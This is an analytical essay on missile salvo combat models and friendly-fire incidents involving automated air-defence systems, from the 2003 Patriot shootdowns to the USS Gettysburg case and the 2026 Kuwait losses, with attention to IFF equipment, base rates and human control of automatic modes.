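Missiles do not always fail independently. Armstrong gives the examples of an attacker who aims a whole salvo in the wrong direction and a defender who confuses every missile with the same countermeasure. He considers two missiles that each have a 50 per cent chance of hitting. If they fail independently, both miss a quarter of the time. If they always hit or miss together, both miss half the time, although the average number of hits is still one. A shared fault in target-recognition software would have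 a similar effect on a whole salvo.

Shared failures can help or hurt the attacker, depending on how accurate its missiles are. If all 12 of A's missiles work together 75 per cent of the time and fail together otherwise, A gets past the threshold in 75 per cent of battles, compared with 39 per cent when failures are independent. Independent failures usually produce just enough misses for B's defences to cope. At 95 per cent accuracy the effect reverses, and A falls short in 5 per cent of battles if failures are shared but in only 2 per cent if they are independent. A common fault therefore does the most harm to weapons with a high average accuracy.

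### Salvos at uncertain targets

Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with Area Fire*, carries Lanchester's distinction between aimed and unaimed fire over to missiles. The attacker knows roughly where the enemy is but cannot tell which radar contacts are warships. Some may be decoys, ships already crippled or vessels of no interest. Armstrong notes that an attacker might prefer to shoot at every contact to avoid the delay of sorting them out, which is exactly the choice that advocates of speed recommend. He multiplies the attacker's missiles by mB, the share that head for a real ship:

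ΔB = (αA·mB − b₃B) / b₁

Suppose B's three ships are among six contacts that look alike, so half of A's 12 missiles go to the wrong ones. B easily stops the other six and loses nothing. To destroy B in one salvo, A would need six ships firing 24 missiles. Being unable to tell the contacts apart therefore reduces A's effective firepower as much as losing half its ships would.

Armstrong finds that aimed missiles roughly follow a square law, in which the ratio between the two forces decides the outcome, while missiles fired into an area follow a roughly linear one. So an outnumbered side with better ships should prefer a battle in which neither side can locate the other precisely, while the more numerous side should work hard to find its targets. Poor targeting information also makes indecisive battles more likely, since many salvos will be too diluted to get through.

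Firing before locating the enemy can still be the right choice. Armstrong describes small patrol boats facing a US task force that will probably sink them before they get close enough to locate it. Waiting is unlikely to get them better information, so firing missiles early in the task force's general direction is better than sinking with the missiles still on board.

Better-armed forces have more to gain from aiming. *A Littoral Combat Model for Land-Sea Missile Engagements* (Mahon, 2007) models warships fighting missile batteries on a coast. Attacking effectively first was still an important advantage, and accurate missiles often let the ships win. Ships that fired into an area rather than at individual targets were at a serious disadvantage unless they fired heavily and had strong defences.

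Haug (2004), in *Using Hughes' Salvo Model to Examine Ship Characteristics in Surface Warfare*, simulated evenly matched fleets and gave one side perfect knowledge of which enemy ships it had already put out of action. This knowledge helped less than one extra missile or interceptor per ship when missiles spread randomly over the targets, but it became a significant advantage when missiles tended to bunch on the same ships. Haug did not test whether a force could tell warships from fishing boats.

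### Checks against real battles

Analysts have tested Lanchester's laws most thoroughly against land battles, and the laws have fitted poorly. Daily records survive for two very large Second World War battles, Kursk on the eastern front and the Ardennes in Belgium and Luxembourg. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted the whole Ardennes campaign. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested the square law, the linear law and the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. None fitted very well or consistently beat the others.

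Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report that in that analysis each law explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in daily losses at Kursk. In a separate analysis, Lucas and another co-author, J. A. Dinges, raised the figure to around 80 per cent by splitting the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals. But predicting the average loss for each phase did equally well, so Lanchester's laws contributed little to the improvement. Pincombe and colleagues also found that the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used did not depend on how many German soldiers were fighting that day. Soviet losses did closely follow the amount of ammunition the Germans fired multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, as one would expect from fire into an area. It seems that the volume of fire mattered at Kursk, but that the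 number of soldiers was a bad measure of it.

Air combat does not fit the square law either. In the British journal *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from several air campaigns and found a persistent difference between attacking and defending that the law does not account for.

Hughes argued that the equations suit fleets better than armies, because ships have no trenches to hide in and win mainly by putting other ships out of action. He relied on work by a student, Thomas Beall, who tested simple models against 14 naval battles of the two world wars. The models reproduced the battles reasonably well when Beall entered what had actually happened, including which ships fired, at whom, for how long and how often they hit. Hughes concluded that without those details no model, however complex, could have predicted the results. Hit probabilities were among the inputs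 Beall found hardest to guess in advance, and many were lower than expected.

There have been too few missile battles between fleets to test the salvo equations properly. Another of Hughes's students, Jeffrey Cares, compared them with 275 computer-simulated battles. The differences were modest and came mostly from several ships shooting at the same target, missiles concentrating on some ships, and sides firing more than they needed. Armstrong compared his random version with a more detailed simulation in 486 scenarios. It matched well except when missile failures were linked, where it underestimated how widely results would vary. Both studies compared one model with another, and Armstrong points out that his doesn't show whether the model resembles real combat.

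The salvo thresholds are therefore good evidence of how unreliable weapons can waste a first strike, but weak evidence of how often they do. The sharp cut-off between nine missiles and ten also depends on Hughes's assumption that defences stop every well-aimed missile until they run out of capacity. In practice, some missiles would get through earlier and results would vary by chance, so the cut-off would be less sharp. A commander choosing when to fire would need to know how accurate his missiles are and how many the enemy can stop, but the enemy has good reason to reduce their accuracy and hide its defensive capacity.

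## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

In the first two weeks of the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Combat models leave out such losses when they treat a shot at the wrong target as a wasted round. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery. Several British and American inquiries followed and disagreed on the main cause.

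A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van where two soldiers watch displays, and several launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the sky and labels each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic modes.

### An automatic mode designed for another war

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from. The engineer said his company had adapted it from Safeguard, a US system built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack, commanders would accept almost any risk of error, and few friendly objects would be up there to hit. Patriot watches much lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly.

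Hawley's early studies suggested that Patriot's automatic logic was too brittle to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that came in too fast for an operator to direct each step of an interception. The Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, and later cut its claim to 24 warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional review, said the best evidence supported between zero and four.

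In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he persuaded nobody. The Army then cut crews' training and used less experienced operators. It also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), his review of the Army's attempts to fit the weapon to its users.

More warnings came just before the invasion. Soldiers in a Patriot battalion in Kuwait told Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who spent time with them, that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A contractor's employee had burst in shouting at them not to fire. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004) reports that the battalion's screens repeatedly showed missiles that did not exist. A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according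 to an internal Army document that Riggs cites.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. When the second began its descent, its flight path matched the criteria a nearby Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery.

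The battery then sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply that triggered no cockpit warning, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

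The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The rules of engagement, a commander's orders on when forces may fire, allowed the crew to shoot at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The crew fired a missile, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, gave the range as 25 kilometres and described the operators as newly trained.

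The RAF's Board of Inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters, not that the weapon was in automatic mode. In the ministry's account the crew decided to launch, whereas Hawley's implies that batteries were already in automatic mode at this stage. In either case, a person could have prevented the shot.

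The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the decision time was under ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. Ten seconds leaves hardly any time to question a display. With a minute, the crew could have spent part of it watching what the object did next, although waiting would have put them in danger if the object had been a missile.

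### The F-16

A day later, on 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, which carried US Central Command's statement. A later Pentagon review found that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

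Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes crews manoeuvring violently, dropping radar-confusing chaff and calling control aircraft to make Patriots break their lock. Lambeth wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. After one battery lost a radar, an F-16 pilot remarked that it had one fewer to aim at his colleagues. A weapon that frightens friendly pilots can therefore lose its radar and its place in the defence without having fired.

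### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. As Hawley understood it, commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected it, and that battery's computer predicted that the missile would land on the battery. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that these matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were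 seeing the same hostile missile.

The tactical director, the officer directing the battle from the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director meant only for the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Two missiles went up, and Lieutenant Nathan White died.

The second look failed because bringing a launcher to ready, which normally comes before the decision to fire, amounted to that decision when the computer was in automatic mode with a hostile track on the screen. A separate approval step, as in semi-automatic mode, would have kept readying the launcher distinct from deciding to fire. Hawley thinks that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

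Accounts of that night conflict. Central Command said the command centre ordered the launch. According to an analysis by the research organisation CNA, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". Riggs, relying on unnamed sources, supports Hawley's version, in which the launch followed automatically. He also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not reconstruct events fully.

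The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference produced a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor homed in on the nearby F/A-18 when its seeker switched on and found no missile. Riggs writes that operators could have pressed a key to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. This check would probably have exposed a mislabelled jet, but a phantom track might have shown a missile's speed.

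Agreement between the batteries was weak evidence on either account, because radars can fail together, as missiles in a salvo can. If shared software or interference caused the same error in both batteries, the second report added almost nothing to the first.

The display at a third battery, about 100 miles to the south, had also relabelled White's companion as a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and spared the aircraft. They had more time because they were farther back. The crew near the front believed they had only seconds left, but the false track that created the apparent threat had also created that deadline.

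### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command put most weight on the Tornado's failed IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported its finding that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the shot, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery, its rules or its crew's training. One of the five was the missile criteria, which engineers had made broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

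In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), McCarthy, an MIT graduate student, analyses the same accident as a failure of the whole system of controls and argues that the battery depended on a single means of identification. The crew had no link to headquarters, so when encrypted IFF failed, they had neither the simpler codes nor anyone else's radar picture to fall back on.

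The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls across the Patriot incidents. Encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, leaving a battery "very much alone". Patriot ran largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator control.

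Hawley traced the problem back to before the war, when operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes mislabelled targets. Developers had not fully corrected this, and crews' training did not cover it. The Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. It also recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

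The F/A-18 case makes it hard to accept that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was the main problem, and that the Army could have repaired it and kept the same fast procedures. If Hawley is right about the false track, there was no aircraft at that point to answer an IFF query, and the lack of a reply would have looked like further evidence of a missile. Better IFF helps only when there is a real aircraft to identify as friendly.

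Hawley is also less hopeful than the Defense Science Board about adding human control. He argues that people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. CNA (2018) also questioned whether human control over the trigger pull is a "panacea". The evidence from 2003 is mixed. Operators approved or enabled both fatal shots, but others held their fire when they had time and reasons for doubt.

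### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. US Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties. But those two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements.

Both figures are correct. The gap between them comes from the base rate, the share of friends and enemies among everything a sensor sees, before any evidence on a particular object. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, the odds against a randomly chosen object being a missile were about 4,556 to one. A "missile" reading changes those odds according to this rule:

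odds after the reading = odds before it × (chance of the reading from a missile / chance of the reading from an aircraft)

For the reading to be right half the time, a missile must therefore be about 4,600 times as likely as an aircraft to produce it. The table shows what different error rates would have meant, assuming the system recognised all nine real missiles.

| Aircraft wrongly read as missiles | False readings in 41,000 sorties | Share of "missile" readings that are right |
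|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 99% |

The fourth row matches the war's record of shots. Even if a system was wrong about only one aircraft in 1,000, more than four in five of its warnings would have been false.

The table shows the combined results of the software, the crews and the rules. The displays alone were much less accurate. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 300, only about 3 per cent of the missile symbols on the screens were real. Crews, or the safeguards around them, must have kept nearly all of the false tracks from leading to a shot, which is some evidence that human checks were worth having. However, his number is a journalist's rough figure, and the Army's official account did not mention the problem.

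The odds were worse for the Tornado than the table suggests. The nine Iraqi missiles were all ballistic, and anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, which Iraq did not fly during the war. The crew could not have been sure of that on the third night, but they had much better reason to doubt the anti-radiation missile label than a ballistic missile warning.

Sorties are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot while others passed several. If every sortie had come within view of all 60 or so Patriot units, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two errors would be a rate of one in 1.2 million. The Defense Science Board made this point to explain why even a very rare failure could kill someone. Two errors are also too few to give a precise rate. If they were independent, the true rate could plausibly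 be anywhere from one in 6,000 sorties to one in 170,000.

Automatic mode makes more sense when an enemy fires far more missiles. If Iraq had launched 900 instead of nine, and the system had misread one aircraft in 1,000, about 96 per cent of the objects it identified as missiles would have been missiles, even though the software would have been no better and would still have threatened the same 41 aircraft. Crews at Karbala had some reason to think they were in this situation, because intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads.

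### The case for the automatic mode

The Army had sent Patriot to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as confirmed successes and one as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. Army commanders said one early interception protected a camp of 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

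Manual control could hardly have been fast enough for ballistic missile defence. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used automatic mode, accepts that this kind of defence has too many steps and too little time for a person to direct each one. He adds that operators who distrust the machine and interfere too much could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

Critics doubted the record at first, partly because of the inflated claims of 1991. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had challenged those claims, said he would have to see the data. He pointed out that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were easier to hit than Scuds. The Defense Science Board's review was more reliable than the wartime announcements because the board required confirmation from other sensors. The board conceded that the targets were fairly slow but thought their short range still made them somewhat demanding.

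Firing on doubtful evidence can be right if missing a real missile would do enough harm. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 100 people on average and a mistaken shot kills two. Firing then saves lives on average if the chance that the target is a real missile is above about 2 per cent. This argument is strong for a ballistic missile falling on a crowded camp, but much weaker for an anti-radiation missile, which mainly threatens one radar and the people near it. The calculation also includes only immediate deaths.

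### The speed that Patriot lost

The shootdowns took away much of the speed that automatic mode was meant to provide. After the first, someone had to bring the launchers out of standby before every shot. After the second, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. It had to approve each engagement, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley concludes that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". No Patriot fired again during the campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

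Trench Art reports a less complete restriction, in which commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the simpler, unencrypted IFF. In either account, crews had less freedom to fire than before the Tornado was shot down. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. If crews had taken a few extra seconds before firing from the start, and had shot down no friendly aircraft, they might well have been able to fire faster by April than they could under the restrictions.

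Crews lost confidence too. On the day after White's death, Riggs reports, the battery that had shot him down had lost contact with its command centre when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles. Its officers had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the display and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft, so the officers were probably right. But if one of the 15 had been a real missile, they might have let it through.

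### What the Army changed

The Army modified Patriot's software and tested a new battalion command post, the Fire Coordination Center, meant to move firing decisions from two people in a van to a team with more complete information. Hawley took part in the tests and saw too many errors like those of 2003. He blamed much of this on training, which still focused more on completing exercises than on building judgement. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, and instructors were teaching crews to question the computer's labels. But training had not become much longer, and crews still changed jobs before they became experts.

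A later Army manual, quoted by Brookings, requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use automatic. This division makes sense, since ballistic missiles leave the least time to respond. But it depends on correct identification, so it would not by itself have saved either aircraft in 2003. The computer had labelled one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

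Similar mistakes have since happened with other systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members survived. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, notes that everyone involved had a newer form of encrypted IFF and a shared data link, both of which the battery in Kuwait had lacked.

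## Telling friend from foe in fast combat

USS Gettysburg and the Navy jet it shot down in 2024 both carried a newer encrypted IFF system than the one that failed in 2003. Like every IFF system, the newer one can show that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile.

### Question, answer and symbol

A ship, battery or fighter sends a coded radio signal towards an object on its radar. If the object is a friendly aircraft, its transponder, a radio that recognises the code, replies automatically. The sender's equipment checks the reply, works out which radar contact it came from, and marks that contact as friendly on the operator's screen. This takes a fraction of a second and requires no action from the pilot.

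If no valid reply arrives, the contact stays "unknown". In *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology*, a study of ways to stop aircraft hitting their own troops, US Air Force major Larkin (2005) notes that such systems sort targets only into "friendly" and "unknown". Crews have to decide by other means whether an unknown is an enemy.

A friendly aircraft may not identify itself for many reasons. Its transponder may be broken, as the Tornado's was in 2003, or hold out-of-date codes. Pilots sometimes switch theirs off over enemy territory because a reply can give away their position. Jamming can drown out the query or the reply. An ally may have incompatible equipment, and an airliner has a civil transponder with no military codes. The side sending the query can also be at fault, if its receiver loses a good reply or its software attaches the reply to the wrong contact.

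A fault in the equipment that sends the identification query is worse than a fault in one aircraft's reply equipment, because it can make all friendly aircraft seem silent at the same time. If 100 friendly aircraft and five enemy missiles come within range of a ship in one night, and missiles never reply, such a fault could make all 105 seem silent.

| Friends that fail to show as friendly | Silent friends | Silent missiles | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
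|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 100% | 100 | 5 | 5% |

In the last row, silence carries no information, so the chance that a silent contact is a missile is 5 per cent, the base rate among all contacts. Operators who think their equipment is in the state described by the first row, when it is really in the last, will be 83 per cent sure that a silent contact is a missile. They can interpret silence correctly only if they know how well the IFF is working that night.

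### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The encrypted IFF that performed badly in 2003 was Mode 4, a Cold War system. An enemy could record a Mode 4 question and replay it to make aircraft reveal themselves. The United States and its NATO allies have since moved to Mode 5, mostly around 2020. Mode 5 has stronger encryption and ties each exchange to the time of day, so a recorded question soon stops working. Its signals are harder to jam, and aircraft can use it to report their own positions. Just before firing, a shooter can also send a last-chance question, which a transponder answers even if the crew has set it to standby.

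These changes make it harder for an enemy to pass as a friend, and they remove some of the reasons a friend might not reply. They don't help identify an airliner, an ally who has not bought the equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or a missing code. They also don't help when a valid reply never reaches the screen. Investigators recorded missing Mode 5 displays among the faults on Gettysburg, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

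### How often forces hit their own side

Military writers long put friendly fire at less than 2 per cent of casualties. In *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, Steinweg, a US Army colonel, reviewed medical studies and official casualty reports from most twentieth-century wars and found a consistent rate of 10 to 15 per cent. In *Friendly Fire* (1992), Sa'adah, an Army doctor, called the 2 per cent figure "nonsense" and put the real rate at five or possibly ten times as much. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reported at least 10 per cent in the few wars with good data.

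The best-known figure comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. Other official accounts give 17 per cent, but that figure covers the injured as well as the dead, according to *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999), a Pentagon news article. The count also depended on how thoroughly anyone investigated. Larkin cites a Washington Post story from August 1991 whose headline said that the friendly-fire tally had tripled.

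Both percentages depend on how many Americans the enemy killed, so neither measures how careless US forces were. Iraqi forces killed only 113. If they had killed ten times as many, and US forces had made the same mistakes, friendly fire would have accounted for 3 per cent of the deaths. The United States had more than half a million troops in the region, and friendly fire killed roughly one in 15,000 of them. Even low estimates of Iraqi military deaths exceed a thousand, so US forces killed well over twenty enemies for each friend. In the simple model of friendly fire between whole forces, a side that doubled its kill rate lost the benefit only once it killed one friend for every two enemies. By that measure, friendly fire came nowhere near making the United States lose the war.

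*Who Goes There* reports that fear of fratricide has constrained tactics and that fratricide can cause friction between allies. In 1991, US A-10 aircraft killed nine British soldiers, which led to a considerable political row in Britain.

The totals also mix very different kinds of error. Larkin lists eleven incidents in 1991 in which aircraft attacked their own side on the ground or at sea, killing eleven Americans as well as the nine British soldiers. Seven of the Americans died because a weapon malfunctioned, and better identification would not have saved them. Two more died when Apache helicopter pilots, called in at night to find suspected Iraqi vehicles, lost their bearings and fired at the wrong place. Four of the eleven incidents involved anti-radiation missiles, which homed in on two US radars and two US warships, killing one person and wounding three. Such a missile cannot tell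 whose radar it is homing in on. These four incidents come closest to the mistakes an autonomous weapon might make.

Comparisons with earlier wars are also difficult because the weapons responsible have changed. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the US Army's combat experience, attributes almost 75 per cent of earlier twentieth-century friendly-fire incidents to air and artillery fire. In 1991 aircraft caused about a third of the American friendly-fire deaths, and ground forces shooting at each other caused most of the rest. An Army major told Garamone that weapons could now kill at a greater range than crews could identify a target.

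Investigators cannot always tell whether friendly or enemy fire killed someone. At Nasiriyah in 2003, an air controller sent two A-10s to attack a Marine company because he did not know it had moved ahead of him. Investigators could not determine which side's fire killed ten of the Marines who died there, because both had hit the same men. The fratricide rate for the whole campaign depends on whether those ten are counted. The A-10s attacked for 15 minutes, which also makes it hard to blame the incident on a decision made in seconds.

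The figure for the years after 2001 is much lower, though it comes from a weak source. StrategyPage (2010), a military news site, counted 55 US Army friendly-fire incidents and 30 deaths up to 2010, about 1 per cent of combat deaths. Better equipment may have helped. But roadside bombs killed many of the Americans who died in Iraq and Afghanistan, and those deaths lower friendly fire's share of the total because they gave no one a chance to mistake a friend for an enemy.

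### The Ukrainian F-16

On 26 August 2024, Ukraine lost its first US-made F-16 fighter and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, during a large Russian attack. He had already destroyed three cruise missiles and a drone, according to European Security & Defence's *Ukraine has lost its first F-16 with the cause remaining unconfirmed* (2024). Ukraine's general staff said it lost contact with him as he approached the next target, according to FlightGlobal.

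Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, blamed the loss of the F-16 on a Ukrainian Patriot and poor coordination between units, but Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) noted that she offered no evidence. The head of the air force rejected her claim, and President Zelensky dismissed him on 30 August. According to Business Insider, The New York Times first quoted a Western official who saw "indications" of a Patriot hit, and a day later quoted two senior US officials who thought friendly fire unlikely. A later Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine's F-16 Fighter Jet*, revived the Patriot theory. The Journal's sources suggested that the Patriots sent to Ukraine lacked Link 16, a secure network through which aircraft, ships and batteries share sensor data. No official finding appears to have settled the question.

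If a Patriot did hit him, the most likely difficulty was clutter, because a fighter chasing cruise missiles flies close behind the objects that ground crews are trying to shoot down. Until investigators publish a cause, the case can only illustrate the danger and is not evidence of which mode the battery was in.

### USS Gettysburg

The December 2024 shootdown is far better documented, because the US Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later. Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the Harry S. Truman aircraft carrier group. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.

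The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Shortly before the shooting, the cruiser reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and the group's radar plane also had a fault.

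The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch then took over in the cruiser's control room without being told that the IFF was faulty. Two Super Hornets coming in to land on the carrier appeared as "unknown". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on Gettysburg also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. That belief did as much harm as the broken IFF, because a crew that thinks no friends are left in the air will take any silent contact for an enemy, however unreliable the equipment. A jet landing on a carrier also flies towards the same ship that a missile would target.

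Gettysburg fired at the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later it fired at the second, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," yet for almost five minutes the officer overseeing the battle for the carrier group gave no order to hold fire.

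One error about what was in the sky led to two shots within about a minute, and nearly to a third. The two launches came too close together for even a quick order to help much, but an order could have mattered a great deal if the crew had fired at the third aircraft.

Investigators called the captain's decision wrong, given all the information available to him. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training and cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. Officers who briefed reporters also blamed the flaw in how IFF worked with the ship's combat system. Other ships had the same flaw, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting the system's software.

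These explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. Syms (2008), a British defence analyst, describes how the UK Ministry of Defence faced the same problem after 1991. It could improve awareness of where everyone was, IFF devices or training, and its scientists found it hard to say which would be the most cost-effective. All three had failed on Gettysburg, so we cannot tell from that case which repair would have been enough.

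Earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at a US Reaper drone, but a fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching the drone, according to a press report reposted by the Brazilian news site Ubiratã Online.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port.

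Early commentary blamed a Patriot battery, and some of it blamed AI. New Lines Magazine reported that this was the general consensus, although The Wall Street Journal had already named a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Journal reported that a single Hornet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed this account but could not confirm it.

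Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites its own sources and a former US fighter pilot in support of the theory that a fighter shot down the F-15Es. The pilot thought the crews' survival pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. But he was puzzled, because a pilot on air defence should first send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, fly close enough to look. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and even one that doesn't reply gives no reason to fire unless it behaves aggressively. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

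Later accounts add less information than their confident wording suggests. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated in May, as fact, that a Kuwaiti Hornet shot down all three. But the 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists only friendly fire over Kuwait and gives no cause. In the Brazilian aviation report *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga (2026) writes that images suggest an F/A-18's missile hit at least one of the jets, and that the reasons for the misidentification remain partly unexplained.

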